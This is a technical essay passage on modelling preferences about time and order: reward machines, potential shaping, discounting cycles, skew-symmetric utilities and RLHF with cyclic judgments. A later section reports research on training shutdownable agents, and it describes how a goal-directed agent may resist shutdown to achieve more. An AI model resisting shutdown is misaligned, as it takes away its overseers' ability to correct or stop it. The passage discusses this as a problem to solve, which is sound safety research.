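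Learning a machine in this way helps the agent more than the designer. The algorithm works out which past facts explain the rewards, but the rewards must already depend on those facts. If the designer forgets to penalise entering without permission, the learned machine won't track whether the agent asked.

Some events depend on the past, such as a car having kept a safe distance for the last three seconds. Gómez Ruiz, Dang and Donzé (2026), in *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics*, define events with formulas about how measurements change over time. This keeps the reward machine small and readable, but the event detector needs memory. They therefore suggest telling the agent how close each formula is to being true or false. This works best for formulas about short periods, because a condition on a whole episode may stay undecided until the end.

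### The smallest memory that fits the preferences

Instead of guessing what to remember, one can derive it from the preferences. Haskell (2026), in *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes*, does this for an agent that chooses how much to consume in each of a fixed number of periods. Two histories count as equivalent if

- they end in the same physical state,
- the agent values every plan for the future equally after both, and
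- they remain equivalent after any identical next step.

The agent only has to remember which group of equivalent histories its own belongs to. For example, suppose its enjoyment depends on a habit level that starts at 0 and moves halfway towards each period's consumption. Consuming 2 and then 3 raises the habit to 1 and then 2. Consuming 4 and then 2 raises it to 2 and leaves it there. If the past matters only through the habit, the agent can treat these histories as the same, because both end at 2.

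The preferences don't have to be additive. Haskell's formula for the value of a plan has two parts. One reduces the uncertain future to a single value, which may be an average or something more cautious, and the other combines that value with current consumption. Both parts may depend on the agent's memory. Haskell proves that, under certain axioms, this grouping of histories is the coarsest one that supports such a step-by-step calculation, meaning that any other memory that works must separate all the histories that this one separates.

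An agent that plans with this memory does as well as one that remembers everything, as long as its available options don't depend on anything else in the past. If they do, the agent has to remember those parts of the past too, even if its preferences don't depend on them.

The result doesn't guarantee that the memory will be small. If every difference between histories affects what the agent wants, the smallest memory is the whole history. Finding the groups also requires knowing the agent's preferences after every history, which a designer or learner usually doesn't know. One of the axioms is dynamic consistency, so the result doesn't apply to people who plan to wait for a larger payment and then change their minds.

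Behaviour may not reveal why a past event matters. After a host refuses them entry, a visitor may avoid asking the next host, either because they expect another refusal or because they now dislike asking. Haskell gives further conditions under which the memory splits into one part for beliefs and another for tastes.

### Preferences that memory cannot repair

Adding memory to the state helps only when the preferences have a utility function. Bowling and colleagues give the example of a risk-averse agent that receives 0 or 1 at random and then wants to choose the opposite. They note that a larger state solves this problem. If the state records the random reward, the designer can reward the agent for choosing the opposite.

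But this only makes the right strategy optimal; it doesn't reproduce the agent's ranking of gambles. Suppose the agent values a gamble at its average total minus three times the variance. Certain totals of 0 and 1 are worth 0 and 1, but a fair coin toss between them is worth 0.5 − 3 × 0.25 = −0.25, which is less than either. Expected utility always ranks the toss between the two certain totals, whatever the state contains.

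A preference cycle causes the same difficulty even when every outcome is certain. If the options in the cycle stay the same however much the agent remembers, no utility function can represent the preferences, so there is none from which to calculate the rewards.

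## What can a graph with weighted edges say about preferences?

A utility function gives each option one number, which rules out preference cycles. A graph with weighted edges gives a number to each pair of options, so it can record preferences that no utility function can represent. The rewards in a Markov decision process also form a graph with weighted edges, but its edges and weights mean something different.

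### Two graphs with the same weights

In a transition graph, the nodes are states and the weight of an edge is the reward for moving along it. A trajectory's score is the sum of the weights on its path. In a comparison graph, the nodes are options, and the weight of the edge from X to Y is how much better the agent thinks Y is than X. A negative weight means the agent thinks Y is worse. The agent doesn't collect these weights over its life.

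| Edge | Weight | In a transition graph | In a comparison graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 4 | The move earns 4 | B is better than A by 4 |
| B to C | 1 | The move earns 1 | C is better than B by 1 |
| C to A | −2 | The move costs 2 | A is worse than C by 2 |

In the comparison graph, the edge from B back to A must have a weight of −4, because it represents the same comparison in reverse. In the transition graph, moving from B back to A may not be possible, and if it is, the move has its own reward, which could also be 4.

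The blog post *a confusion about preference orderings* shows why preferring one state to another is different from moving to it. Suppose an agent in state A prefers C to A and A to B, but can reach C only through B. It should go to B, even though it likes B less than A. An agent that moved only to states it preferred to its current one would stay in A forever. If we redrew the arrow between A and B to match the plan, the agent's "preferences" would change every time it thought of a new route.

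### Potentials and loop sums

A potential function gives each node X a number φ(X) so that every edge from X to Y has weight φ(Y) − φ(X). A graph has a potential function exactly when the weights around every closed loop add up to zero.

If there is a potential function, the sum around the triangle is

[φ(B) − φ(A)] + [φ(C) − φ(B)] + [φ(A) − φ(C)] = 0

because the potentials cancel.

For the converse, suppose the edges A to B, B to C and C to A have weights a, b and c, with a + b + c = 0. Set φ(A) = 0, φ(B) = a and φ(C) = a + b. The differences in φ along the first two edges are then a and b, as required. The difference along the third edge is φ(A) − φ(C) = −(a + b), which equals c because the weights add up to zero.

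The same method works in any connected graph. We give one node the number 0 and every other node the total weight of a path to it from that first node, changing the sign of the weight of any edge the path follows backwards. If all loop sums are zero, the choice of path doesn't matter, because going out along one path and back along another with a different total would make a loop with a non-zero sum. Starting from a number other than 0 shifts every potential by the same amount.

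When every pair of nodes has an edge, checking the triangles is enough, since any longer loop splits into triangles whose shared edges cancel. This isn't enough when edges are missing, because a ring of four nodes with no diagonals, for example, has no triangles to check, but the sum around it may not be zero.

Requiring a potential greatly restricts the edge weights. Ten options have 45 pairs, but once nine differences connecting all ten options are fixed, the potential determines the other 36. The triangle in the table has no potential because its weights sum to 4 + 1 − 2 = 3 around the cycle, and a potential would require a sum of 0.

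### A patrol that earns on every round

If an undiscounted transition graph has a potential function, only the endpoints of a trajectory matter. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh build the potential for this path-oblivious case by adding up the rewards along any trajectory to each state.

Preferences can be coherent here even when the loop sum is non-zero. Suppose A, B and C are a gate, a warehouse and an office, and a guard robot earns the rewards in the table. One round earns 3 and ten rounds earn 30, so the robot prefers ten rounds to one, and one to staying at the gate. There is no contradiction, because the three trajectories are different outcomes even though they all end at the gate. If the rewards had a potential function, a round would earn 0 in total and the robot would have no reason to patrol.

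Discounting changes the test. Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022), in *Calculus on MDPs*, adapt the mathematics of force fields to rewards with a discount factor γ. In physics, the work done by gravity depends only on where an object starts and ends. The corresponding rewards have the form

reward for moving from X to Y = γφ(Y) − φ(X)

Over T steps from s to s′, these rewards add up to γ^T × φ(s′) − φ(s) after discounting, so loops no longer sum to zero. With γ = 0.9 and a potential of 10 at the gate, a three-step loop from the gate back to itself earns 7.29 − 10 = −2.71. Two trajectories with the same start, end and length still earn the same amount. If the trajectories go on forever and the potential is bounded, the same start is enough.

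Jenner and colleagues also give a local test, similar to checking triangles. It compares pairs of two-step trajectories that start in the same state and meet again in another. The rewards have a potential function if the two trajectories in every such pair yield the same reward, and if any two moves out of a state can be continued so that they meet after one more step.

### Reward shaping

Designers use potentials to give an agent hints without changing what it should do. Suppose a robot in a hall has to go through a doorway to reach a dock. It earns 2 for docking and then stays there, and γ is 0.9. Docking takes two steps, so the plan is worth 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. To encourage the robot to find the doorway, the designer gives the doorway a potential of 5 and the hall and dock a potential of 0 each.

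| Plan | No hint | Hint of φ(Y) − φ(X) | Hint of γφ(Y) − φ(X) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go through the doorway and dock | 1.8 | 2.3 | 1.8 |
| Go to the doorway and stay there | 0 | 5 | 0 |

With the plain difference as a hint, the robot earns 5 for reaching the doorway, and its best choice is to stop there. With the discounted version, it earns 4.5 for getting there but loses 0.5 for every further step it stays. Those losses add up to 4.5 after discounting, so stopping there yields a total of zero and docking is best again.

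Ng, Harada and Russell introduced this method, called potential shaping, in 1999. It works because the hint subtracts the potential of the starting state from the value of every endless plan. If an episode stops after a fixed number of steps, the potential of the last state still counts, so the hint can favour plans that end in a state with a high potential. The potential may also depend on the time step, so a designer can offer a bonus for being somewhere by a certain date, and the hint will cancel it later.

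For the same reason, potential shaping can't help the visitor who wants to ask before entering. All four double trips start and end in W and take the same amount of time, so a potential that depends only on the state adds the same amount to each.

Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that potential shaping is the only kind of added reward that never changes the best policies, whatever the environment turns out to be. Their proof allowed for environments in which any state might lead directly to any other. A designer can usually rule out some of these transitions. In a grid world, for example, the designer may not know where the walls are, but knows that the agent can't jump across the map. Jenner and colleagues prove that such knowledge often doesn't make any other kind of added reward safe. Potential shaping is still the only safe addition as long as, whenever a state can lead to two different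 next states, different actions could lead to each.

They also show that any reward function splits into a potential part and a remainder. In an undiscounted graph whose edges all count equally, the remainder is a flow in which as much reward enters each state as leaves it. The guard's rewards split like this:

| Edge | Reward | Potential part | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 4 | 3 | 1 |
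| B to C | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| C to A | −2 | −3 | 1 |

The potential part cancels on every round of the patrol, so only the remainder can make the patrol worthwhile. Jenner and colleagues compare reward functions by their remainders, so two functions that differ only by potential shaping count as the same.

### Strengths that do not fit together

In a comparison graph, a potential function is a utility function, and the same remainder measures how much the comparisons conflict. The agent in the first table rates B 4 above A and C 1 above B, which implies that C should be 5 above A. But when it compares A and C directly, it rates C only 2 above A.

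Together, the three comparisons rank C first, B second and A last, so there is no preference cycle and the agent can choose between sure outcomes. The conflict appears when it chooses between B and a fair coin toss over A and C. If it uses the differences of 4 and 1, the utilities of A, B and C are 0, 4 and 5, and it prefers B, with a utility of 4, to the toss, with an expected utility of 2.5. If it uses the differences of 1 and 2, the utilities are 0, 1 and 2, and it is indifferent between B and the toss.

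In a cycle, every edge around the loop points the same way, as with weights of 1, 1 and 1. The weights then can't sum to zero, so a graph with a cycle never has a potential function. A graph can also lack a potential function without having a cycle. For example, weights of 4, 1 and −2 around a loop sum to 3, but the −2 edge points the opposite way from the other two.

Combining ratings from several voters can produce conflicting weights even when each voter is consistent. *Resolving von Neumann-Morgenstern Inconsistent Preferences*, an essay by the pseudonymous writer niplav, describes a method in which the weight for each pair is the average difference between its two ratings, counting only voters who rated both options. Suppose one voter rates A at 0 and B at 4, a second rates B at 0 and C at 1, and a third rates A at 0 and C at 2. These ratings produce the conflicting graph above.

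The test also assumes that the strengths are on a scale where adding them makes sense, such as dollars. If 1 stands for "slightly better" and 4 for "much better", two slight improvements and a large one need not add up to any particular total. We can then learn little about the agent from a non-zero loop sum, but we can still identify a cycle, because that depends only on which option the agent prefers in each pair.

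### Arrows that depend on where one stands

Options can also vary continuously. In a 2020 post for the research group Convergence Analysis, based on ideas from Justin Shovelain, Michael Aird represents preferences as a vector field. Each point is a possible state of the world, such as a particular level of wealth and security. An arrow at each point shows which way the agent would like to move, and its length shows how strongly. In his example, the arrows are longest when security is low, and they turn towards wealth as security rises.

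If the arrows fit together, they point uphill on a utility function. If they don't, the field has curl, which is the continuous version of a non-zero loop sum. Suppose that the pull towards security is always 1 and the pull towards wealth equals the current level of security. Starting with no wealth or security, a person then makes four changes:

1. Gaining a unit of security is worth 1.
2. Gaining a unit of wealth, with security at 1, is worth 1.
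3. Giving up the security costs 1.
4. Giving up the wealth, with security at 0, costs nothing.

The person is back where they started, but the changes add up to an improvement of 1. No arrow points towards less wealth or less security, so the arrows don't form a circle. The field has curl because security makes wealth more attractive, but wealth doesn't make security more attractive. A utility function would require the two effects to be equal.

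Aird also gives an example of a full cycle, in which Alice prefers car A to B, B to C, C to D, and D to A. He plots the cars by weight and sportiness and draws a field that roughly fits her choices. The field predicts that with a light car she would want a heavier and sportier one, and with a heavy car she would want one that is heavier still but less sporty. Aird says that many other fields would fit about as well and that he has no precise method for choosing between them, so these predictions are only illustrations.

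Arrows that depend on where the agent is can look inconsistent when they aren't. Someone in the city may long for the countryside, and then long for the city after moving. If the city and the countryside are the only options, no single weight can represent both wishes. Once we add the places in between, the arrows point inwards from both ends, and the utility function peaks in a suburb.

A commenter on Aird's post objects to treating curl as a fault. The commenter argues that if the points are states of the world, it is reasonable to want to keep moving, even in a circle or a spiral. If the points are entire histories, a circular preference is inconsistent, but then it isn't clear what the arrows would mean. As with the two kinds of graph discussed earlier, a loop is harmless when the arrows mean "I would like to go that way next", as in the guard's patrol, but inconsistent when they mean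 "that would be better overall".

### One weight for each pair

Niplav's essay defines a consistent weighted graph by four conditions:

- every two different options have an edge between them,
- no option has an edge to itself,
- the preferences are transitive,
- the weights add up, so that the weight from X to Z is the weight from X to Y plus the weight from Y to Z.

The last condition is that the edge weights around every triangle sum to zero. A graph that meets all four conditions is equivalent to a utility function, up to a constant.

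The essay also explains why weighted graphs can't represent every inconsistent preference. A single weight determines how the agent ranks all lotteries over a pair of options, so it can't represent conflicting rankings of those lotteries. For example, a parent has one treat and two children, Ann and Ben, and wants to give them equal chances of getting it. Let w be the weight of the edge from "Ben gets it" to "Ann gets it". Under expected utility, raising Ann's chance by 0.3 changes the value of the lottery by 0.3 × w. The parent prefers a 50% chance for Ann to a 20% chance, which requires w to be positive, but also prefers a 50% chance to an 80% chance, which requires w to be negative.

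Two edges with positive weights, one in each direction, show a conflict but not where it is. From them, we couldn't tell whether the parent prefers 50% to 80% or the other way round. The essay concludes that weighted graphs can't represent the choices that Allais described either. A list of preferences between all possible lotteries could record everything, but the list would be infinite and may have no compact description.

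We could instead put an arrow at every lottery, as niplav suggests in *Turning Some Inconsistent Preferences into Consistent Ones*. For the parent, the lotteries form a line from a 0% to a 100% chance for Ann, and the arrows on both sides point towards 50%. These arrows have a potential function that peaks at 50%, so the parent has a consistent ranking of lotteries. But this function isn't an expected utility, because that would require the same arrow at every point on the line. So a field without curl can still violate the independence axiom.

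### What the nodes stand for

Weighted edges don't help represent preferences about timing or order if the nodes are plain states. In a transition graph of W, A and E, asking before entering and entering before asking still have the same value unless the agent discounts. A comparison graph of the same three states can record that being inside is better than being at the door, but it has no edge to represent a preference for having asked first.

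*A confusion about preference orderings* solves this by using a larger set of nodes that describe how the agent got where it is. Niplav's essay does the same for two trajectories that tie under every reward function. If each node is a whole sequence of states and actions, the two trajectories are different nodes, and a single edge between them can record which one the agent prefers.

On the visitor's original scale, asking first was worth 1, walking away 0 and entering first −3. With these three trajectories as nodes, the edge from "enter, then ask" to "ask, then enter" has a weight of 4. The edges through "walk away" have weights of 3 and 1, which also add up to 4, so the weights are consistent.

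Dated nodes work the same way. If the nodes are "tea at two", "tea at four" and "tea at six", edges from the other two can both point to "tea at four". A sum of Markov rewards can't represent this preference unless the state includes a clock. To record a preference about order, however, a node must mention both events. An edge from "enter at noon" to "enter at one" shows that the host prefers the later visit, but it doesn't show whether the host wants the visitor to ask before entering.

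The drawback is that the number of nodes grows quickly with the number of events or choices. A single event that can happen on any of 30 days needs 30 nodes, but two such events need 900, which makes 404,550 pairs to compare. Ten choices between two options produce 523,776 pairs of trajectories, and twenty produce about 550 billion. A transition graph avoids this growth because many trajectories share the same edges, as in the five-state version of asking and entering. But because a transition graph adds up edge weights, it always ranks trajectories consistently and can't represent a cycle of preferences among them.

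Taking entire histories as options has another problem. niplav (2023) points out that the resulting utility function may be impossible to compute, and that any behaviour is compatible with maximizing expected utility. Whatever an agent does, we can assign utility 1 to the histories in which it does exactly that and 0 to all others. Knowing that an agent has a utility function over histories therefore doesn't help us predict what it will do, unless we also know something about the function.

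A single rule can define many edges. *Toy model piece #4*, a blog post about modelling human preferences, treats a preference as a rule that pairs each world, including its whole history, with another that differs in one respect. In one example, the rule removes one person from the world. For the visitor, the rule could swap the order of asking and entering. It would then cover every pair of histories, of any length, that differ only in that order.

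But such a rule compares histories only within the chains it creates, so it doesn't determine whether a short visit in the right order is better than a long one in the wrong order. It may also be hard to leave everything else unchanged, since a host whose guest walked in unannounced would probably behave differently for the rest of the visit.

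## Can an order with cycles or gaps capture preferences about time?

An agent can care about order without having a cycle or gap in its preferences. For example, the visitor who wants to ask before entering can rank the four double trips completely and transitively. Some theories of preferences about time still give up transitivity or completeness. For each one, we can ask whether the cycle or gap reflects something the agent values or is only a way of coping with conflicting comparisons.

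### A discount factor for each pair of dates

Most discounting models give every date a weight. In *A Theory of (Relative) Discounting* (2007), the economists Efe Ok and Yusufcan Masatlioglu instead give every pair of dates its own discount factor. A person finds x at date t at least as good as y at date s if and only if

u(x) ≥ d(s, t) × u(y)

Here u is the value of an outcome on the day it arrives, and d(s, t) is what a unit of value at date s is worth at date t. Suppose value equals money and d(six months, now) is 0.8. Then 100 in six months is as good as 80 now. In the opposite direction, d(now, six months) is the reciprocal, 1.25.

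In an earlier working paper, *A General Theory of Time Preferences* (2003), they derive this kind of formula from six axioms. They assume that the person can compare any two dated outcomes, and ranks outcomes that arrive on the same day transitively and in the same way whatever the day. Three of the axioms are easy to interpret:

- Every delay has a price. For any payment now, some amount next year is large enough to be at least as good, and some amount is small enough to be no better.
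- Getting a better outcome, or getting the same one sooner, never makes the person worse off.
- No cycle involves only two dates. For example, nobody prefers 100 now to 130 in a year, 130 in a year to 120 in a year, and 120 in a year to 100 now.

Two more axioms require a given delay to change the value of all outcomes by the same proportion. Suppose someone is indifferent between 10 now and 20 tomorrow, and between 30 now and 70 tomorrow. If 20 now is as good as 70 after some longer delay, then 10 now must be as good as 30 after that delay. People who discount small amounts more steeply than large ones generally violate this condition. The sixth axiom excludes some mathematically irregular cases.

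The resulting preferences are transitive exactly when the factors multiply, so that for any three dates

d(r, t) = d(r, s) × d(s, t)

Exponential and hyperbolic discounting both meet this condition. Ok and Masatlioglu also prove that if preferences are transitive and depend only on the length of the delay between two outcomes, discounting must be exponential. So within their theory, anyone who doesn't discount exponentially either treats the same delay differently at different dates or has intransitive preferences.

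The theory covers only some preferences about time. It compares single dated outcomes, so it can't represent a preference for asking before entering, which involves two events. The second axiom also rules out preferring tea at four to tea at two. Without that axiom, we could represent the tea preference by giving four o'clock the highest weight, but weights for single dates never produce a cycle.

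### A cycle of three dated payments

A cycle can appear when the factors for two adjacent intervals don't multiply to the factor for the whole. The following example uses Ok and Masatlioglu's formula but doesn't come from their paper. Suppose the factor is 0.8 for each half-year and 0.7 for the full year. The two half-years together give 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, so dividing the year increases the discount, the pattern Read found in his experiments.

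| Choice | Discounted value of the later payment | Preferred | Strength of preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 now or 123 in six months | 0.8 × 123 = 98.4 | 100 now | ln(100/98.4) ≈ 0.016 |
| 123 in six months or 150 in twelve | 0.8 × 150 = 120 | 123 in six months | ln(123/120) ≈ 0.025 |
| 150 in twelve months or 100 now | 0.7 × 150 = 105 | 150 in twelve months | ln(105/100) ≈ 0.049 |

The last column gives edge weights for a comparison graph, with each edge pointing to the preferred payment. We use logarithms because the formula compares ratios, and logarithms turn products of ratios into sums. The loop sum is

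ln(100/98.4) + ln(123/120) + ln(105/100) = ln(0.70/0.64) ≈ 0.090

The amounts of money cancel, so the loop sum depends only on the discount factors. Whether there is a cycle also depends on the amounts. If the later payments are 120 and 160, the loop sum is still 0.090, but there is no cycle because the person ranks 160 in a year first, 100 now second and 120 in six months last.

Ok and Masatlioglu give a cycle in which the discount factors fail in the opposite direction. Someone prefers 200 dollars next week to 100 today, and 250 in two weeks to 200 next week, but 100 today to 250 in two weeks. If value equals money, the factor for one week must be above 0.8 and the factor for two weeks below 0.4. This person discounts a single two-week delay more heavily than two separate one-week delays. Ok and Masatlioglu call this subadditive discounting, but Read used the term for the opposite case.

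It is hard to say what value such a cycle would express. Dislike of waiting and doubt about later payments affect only the weight of each date. A cycle requires the weight of a date to depend on which other date the person compares it with. Regret might have this effect, since the payment a person turned down could affect how they feel about the one they took. But then we can include the refusal in the description of the outcome, as in "150 in a year, having refused 100 now".

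A simpler explanation is that people ignore small delays. The economist Ariel Rubinstein suggested that people compare only the amounts when two dates seem similar, and Ok and Masatlioglu show that their formula covers many versions of this idea. Suppose a person ignores a delay of one week but multiplies an amount by 0.6 when the delay is two weeks. They prefer 110 next week to 100 today, and 120 in two weeks to 110 next week, but prefer 100 today to 120 in two weeks. This cycle comes from limited attention, and the person might well correct it if someone pointed it out.

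### Choosing when nothing is best

A person whose preferences form a cycle may still be able to choose if the payments become available one at a time. Suppose someone can take 100 now, or wait and take 123 in six months, or wait again and take 150 in twelve. They can plan backwards. In six months they will take the 123, because 150 after another half-year will be worth only 120 to them then. So today they are choosing between 100 now and 123 in six months, and they take the 100. They would prefer 150 in a year, but they know that they wouldn't wait long enough to get it.

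Ok and Masatlioglu prove that plans of this kind exist for a large class of problems, including some with no final date. In some cases the intransitivity does not affect the outcome. For example, when two people take turns proposing how to divide a sum of money, the outcome in a standard model is the same as under exponential discounting if both people plan in this way and the discount factor between now and the next period is the same in both cases.

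If all three payments are available at once, each one loses to another, and planning backwards doesn't help. The decision theorist Peter Fishburn developed a theory in the 1980s that allows such cycles, and his book *Nonlinear Preferences and Utility Theory* (1988) has a section on choosing with them. It uses a skew-symmetric bilinear (SSB) utility function, which gives a number S(A, B) to each pair of options instead of a number to each option. The number is positive if the agent prefers A to B. "Skew-symmetric" means that S(B, A) = −S(A, B). "Bilinear" means that the score of one lottery against another is an average over independent draws from the two:

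S(p, q) = sum over all pairs of p(A) × q(B) × S(A, B)

Expected utility is the special case in which S(A, B) = u(A) − u(B).

With finitely many options, there is always a lottery that no other lottery beats. The proof uses a game in which two players each name a lottery, p and q, and the first player wins S(p, q) from the second. The game is symmetric, so neither player can guarantee a profit. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, each player then has a lottery that scores at least zero against every other, so no lottery beats it.

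For a cycle of three options, each option's probability is proportional to the strength of the preference between the other two. If we use the logarithms above as the strengths, the probabilities are:

- 100 now: 0.025/0.090, or about 28%
- 123 in six months: 0.049/0.090, or about 54%
- 150 in twelve months: 0.016/0.090, or about 18%

Compared with 100 now, the lottery gains 0.18 × 0.049 from the chance of the 150 and loses 0.54 × 0.016 from the chance of the 123. These amounts are equal, so the lottery ties with 100 now. It ties with the other two payments for the same reason.

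These percentages depend on how strong each preference is assumed to be, and preferences between sure payments don't determine that. If every preference in the cycle were equally strong, each payment would have a probability of one third. The agent may also prefer another payment to the one it draws. If it draws 100 now, it would rather have 150 in a year, and someone could try to profit from that.

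SSB utility can't represent every departure from expected utility either. With only two options, it reduces to a single edge weight, so it can't represent the parent who wants to give Ann and Ben equal chances of a treat.

### Lotteries over plans

An agent that makes a series of decisions can treat each policy as an option and look for a lottery over policies that nothing beats. Gilbert, Spanjaard and colleagues, in *Solving MDPs with Skew Symmetric Bilinear Utility Functions* (2015), proposed an algorithm for this in Markov decision processes with a limited number of steps. In a later paper, Gilbert, Zanuttini and colleagues, in *Model-Free Reinforcement Learning with Skew-Symmetric Bilinear Utilities*, adapted the approach to an agent that has to learn how its environment works. They illustrate it with three unusual dice. Two players each choose a die, and the higher roll wins:

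| Die | Possible rolls | Which die it usually beats |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 (chance 1/6) or 4 (5/6) | B, with a chance of 25/36 |
| B | 3 (chance 5/6) or 6 (1/6) | C, with a chance of 21/36 |
| C | 2 (chance 1/2) or 5 (1/2) | A, with a chance of 21/36 |

If the score is the chance of winning minus the chance of losing, A scores 14/36 against B, B scores 6/36 against C, and C scores 6/36 against A. In the unbeaten lottery, A and B are each thrown with probability 3/13, and C with probability 7/13.

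The same numbers can describe a preference about time if a roll of 6 stands for finishing a race in 60 seconds, a roll of 5 for 61 seconds, and so on up to 65 seconds for a roll of 1. The dice then become three driving styles, each of which usually beats one of the others. The driver's preference about time is transitive, because faster is always better. The cycle arises because the driver compares styles by their chance of winning. All three styles average 62.5 seconds, so a driver who cared about the average would be indifferent between them.

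Gilbert and colleagues use a car race to argue for comparing chances of winning. Driving too fast may take the car off the track and eliminate it. Any finish is better than elimination, and a faster finish is better than a slower one. With ordinary rewards, a designer has to choose a penalty for elimination, and different penalties produce very different driving. The agent needs only the ranking of results to compute the chance of beating a rival.

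The learning method reduces to ordinary reinforcement learning. Once the opponent's lottery is fixed, each final result has an expected score against it, which the agent can treat as the reward for ending there. For example, if the opponent throws A two-thirds of the time and B one-third, a roll of 5 has an expected score of 17/18 − 1/18 = 16/18, because it loses only to a 6. The agent repeatedly learns the best reply to the mixture of policies it has used so far. Gilbert and colleagues prove that this mixture converges to within a small margin of an unbeaten lottery. The scores depend only on the final state, so that state must record any timing or order that matters.

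Planning backwards can fail here. Suppose the agent first decides whether to throw A and, if it declines, chooses between B and C. B usually beats C, so an agent that plans backwards assumes it would choose B. A usually beats B, so it throws A. But declining A and then throwing C usually beats throwing A. *Complexity of Solving Decision Trees with Skew-Symmetric Bilinear Utility* shows that finding the best plan is NP-hard if the agent can't randomise, but takes polynomial time if it can.

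### Learning from conflicting comparisons

Researchers have used the same idea to train AI systems on human judgments. In the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of outputs, a reward model learns to score the preferred outputs higher, and the system learns to produce high-scoring outputs. A single score per output can't represent a cycle. *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Swamy, Dann and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that doesn't use a reward model. The agent produces several trajectories, and each one's reward depends on how often it wins comparisons against the agent's other recent trajectories. The agent in effect plays the two-player game against itself, and the paper proves that its average behaviour approaches an unbeaten lottery.

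In one experiment, three groups of simulated raters each had a transitive ranking of three options, but their combined preferences formed a cycle. The new method found the unbeaten lottery almost exactly for many group sizes, while an agent with a reward model usually chose a single option. An unbeaten lottery is a reasonable compromise between the groups. However, no group has a circular preference, because these cycles come only from pooling.

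Swamy and colleagues tested a preference about timing separately. Simulated robots had to earn as much reward as possible, but no more than a fixed limit in the last quarter of each episode. A robot that kept to the limit and earned at a steady rate could collect at most four times the limit in total, so a higher total meant it had earned faster early on and then slowed down. The new method consistently exceeded four times the limit, while the reward-model method often struggled to.

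This preference has no cycle, since we can rank trajectories by their total reward and put those that break the limit last. The reward model was at a disadvantage because it was Markov, and adding a clock and a running total for the last quarter to the state would fix that. The experiment is therefore evidence for comparing whole trajectories, but not for allowing cycles. The method is also weaker when raters make random errors, because it has no model to average them out. With such errors, it did about as well as the reward-model method in some environments and noticeably worse in others.

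Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) later studied how often pooled judgments form cycles. In *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, they prove that a reward model can represent the majority's preferences among a set of responses if and only if those preferences contain no cycle. They then assume that at least three people rank the responses at random, with some responses more likely than others to rank highly. Under this assumption, the chance of a cycle quickly approaches 1 as the number of responses grows.

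A cycle among mediocre responses needn't matter if one response beats all the others. Liu and colleagues prove that training on pairwise comparisons leads to a mixture of responses exactly when no response beats every other by majority. With three raters, the chance that such a winner exists is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of responses, so 100 times as many responses make it about ten times lower. These probabilities assume random rankings. If one answer to a question is clearly correct, most raters will probably put it first however many wrong answers there are.

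### Preferences only between trajectories of equal length

Gaps are more directly about time in a proposal for making AI agents easier to shut down. An agent with a goal may resist shutdown because it could achieve more by running for longer. Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, suggest training agents to have preferences only between trajectories of the same length, measured as time until shutdown. By their definition, an agent prefers X to Y if it always chooses X over Y, and it lacks a preference if it chooses between them at random.

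Suppose the agent can collect one or two coins before an early shutdown, or three before a late one. It prefers two coins early to one coin early, but has no preference between either of these trajectories and three coins late. This lack of preference can't be indifference, because if both early trajectories were exactly as good as the late one, transitivity would make them as good as each other. In a comparison graph, the short and long trajectories form two groups with no edges between them.

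To train such agents, Thornley and colleagues run a series of short episodes in the same environment and reduce the reward for lengths that the agent has already chosen often. The reward for a coin of value c in episode i is

λ^(N − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

where λ is a constant between 0 and 1, N is how often the agent has already chosen the current length, k is the number of possible lengths, and m is the most the agent could have collected at that length.

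For example, suppose λ is 0.9, there are two possible lengths and two episodes, and the agent always collects the most it can. It earns 1 in the first episode. In the second, it earns 0.9^0.5 ≈ 0.95 if it repeats the same length and 0.9^(−0.5) ≈ 1.05 if it switches. But the agent can't tell which episode it is in, so it can't plan to switch. If it always chooses the same length, it earns 1.95 in total. If it chooses between the lengths at random with equal probability, it earns 2.00 on average, which is the best it can do. Dividing by m removes any advantage from the long trajectory's larger coins.

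The designers deliberately hide the past from the agent so that it has to randomise. Thornley and colleagues prove that, under the best policies for this reward, the agent chooses between lengths as randomly as possible and collects as much as possible at whichever length it chooses.

The latest version of the paper, from May 2026, reports experiments with agents trained in nine small grid worlds, each with coins and a button that delays shutdown. The agents learned to collect coins effectively for each length of time before shutdown, and to vary that length at random. Learning to collect coins didn't take them many more episodes than it took agents with a conventional reward. This is early evidence from very simple agents, which learned a separate rule for each situation and couldn't have found any unexpected way to resist shutdown.

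An agent that chooses between lengths at random might also choose at random whether to resist shutdown. Thornley and colleagues reply that outside simple grid worlds an agent chooses between lotteries over lengths, because it can never be sure when shutdown will come. They argue that, under further conditions that advanced agents will probably meet, the agent won't give up anything to make one length more likely than another. Resisting shutdown usually requires giving something up, so the agent wouldn't do it. The safety argument therefore depends on these further conditions as well as on the gap, and the grid-world experiments test only the gap. Training the agent to prefer early shutdown instead would be risky, because it might misbehave in order to get shut down.

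Unlike the cycles above, this gap does something a complete and transitive ranking can't. It keeps the agent from caring when shutdown comes while still letting it care about what happens before then. The agent can still have ordinary preferences about timing and order between trajectories of the same length. It can prefer to finish a task sooner, and it can prefer asking and then entering to entering and then asking, because both sequences take the same number of steps.

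## What do cycles and changes of mind over time cost an agent?

A gap in an agent's preferences can be useful, for example if the agent shouldn't care when it is shut down. Cycles are generally considered worse, because a trader who knows about one may be able to take the agent's money. Changes of mind over time can also cost the agent money, but an agent that anticipates them can avoid much of the loss.

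### A pump for the three dated payments

The person in the earlier example prefers 100 now to 123 in six months, 123 in six months to 150 in twelve, and 150 in twelve months to 100 now, because they discount a whole year less than two half-years in a row. Suppose they are about to receive the 100, and a trader offers them three swaps on the same day, taking a fee of 1 out of each payment.

| Swap | Value of what the person gives up | Value of what they get |
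|---|---|---|
| 100 now for 149 in twelve months | 100 | 0.7 × 149 = 104.3 |
| 149 in twelve months for 122 in six | 0.8 × 149 = 119.2 | 122 |
| 122 in six months for 99 now | 0.8 × 122 = 97.6 | 99 |

The person accepts all three swaps and ends up with 99 instead of 100. A trader who took 1% off all three payments in each round could repeat the swaps, because the ratios between the payments would stay the same. After 69 rounds the person would have about 50 left.

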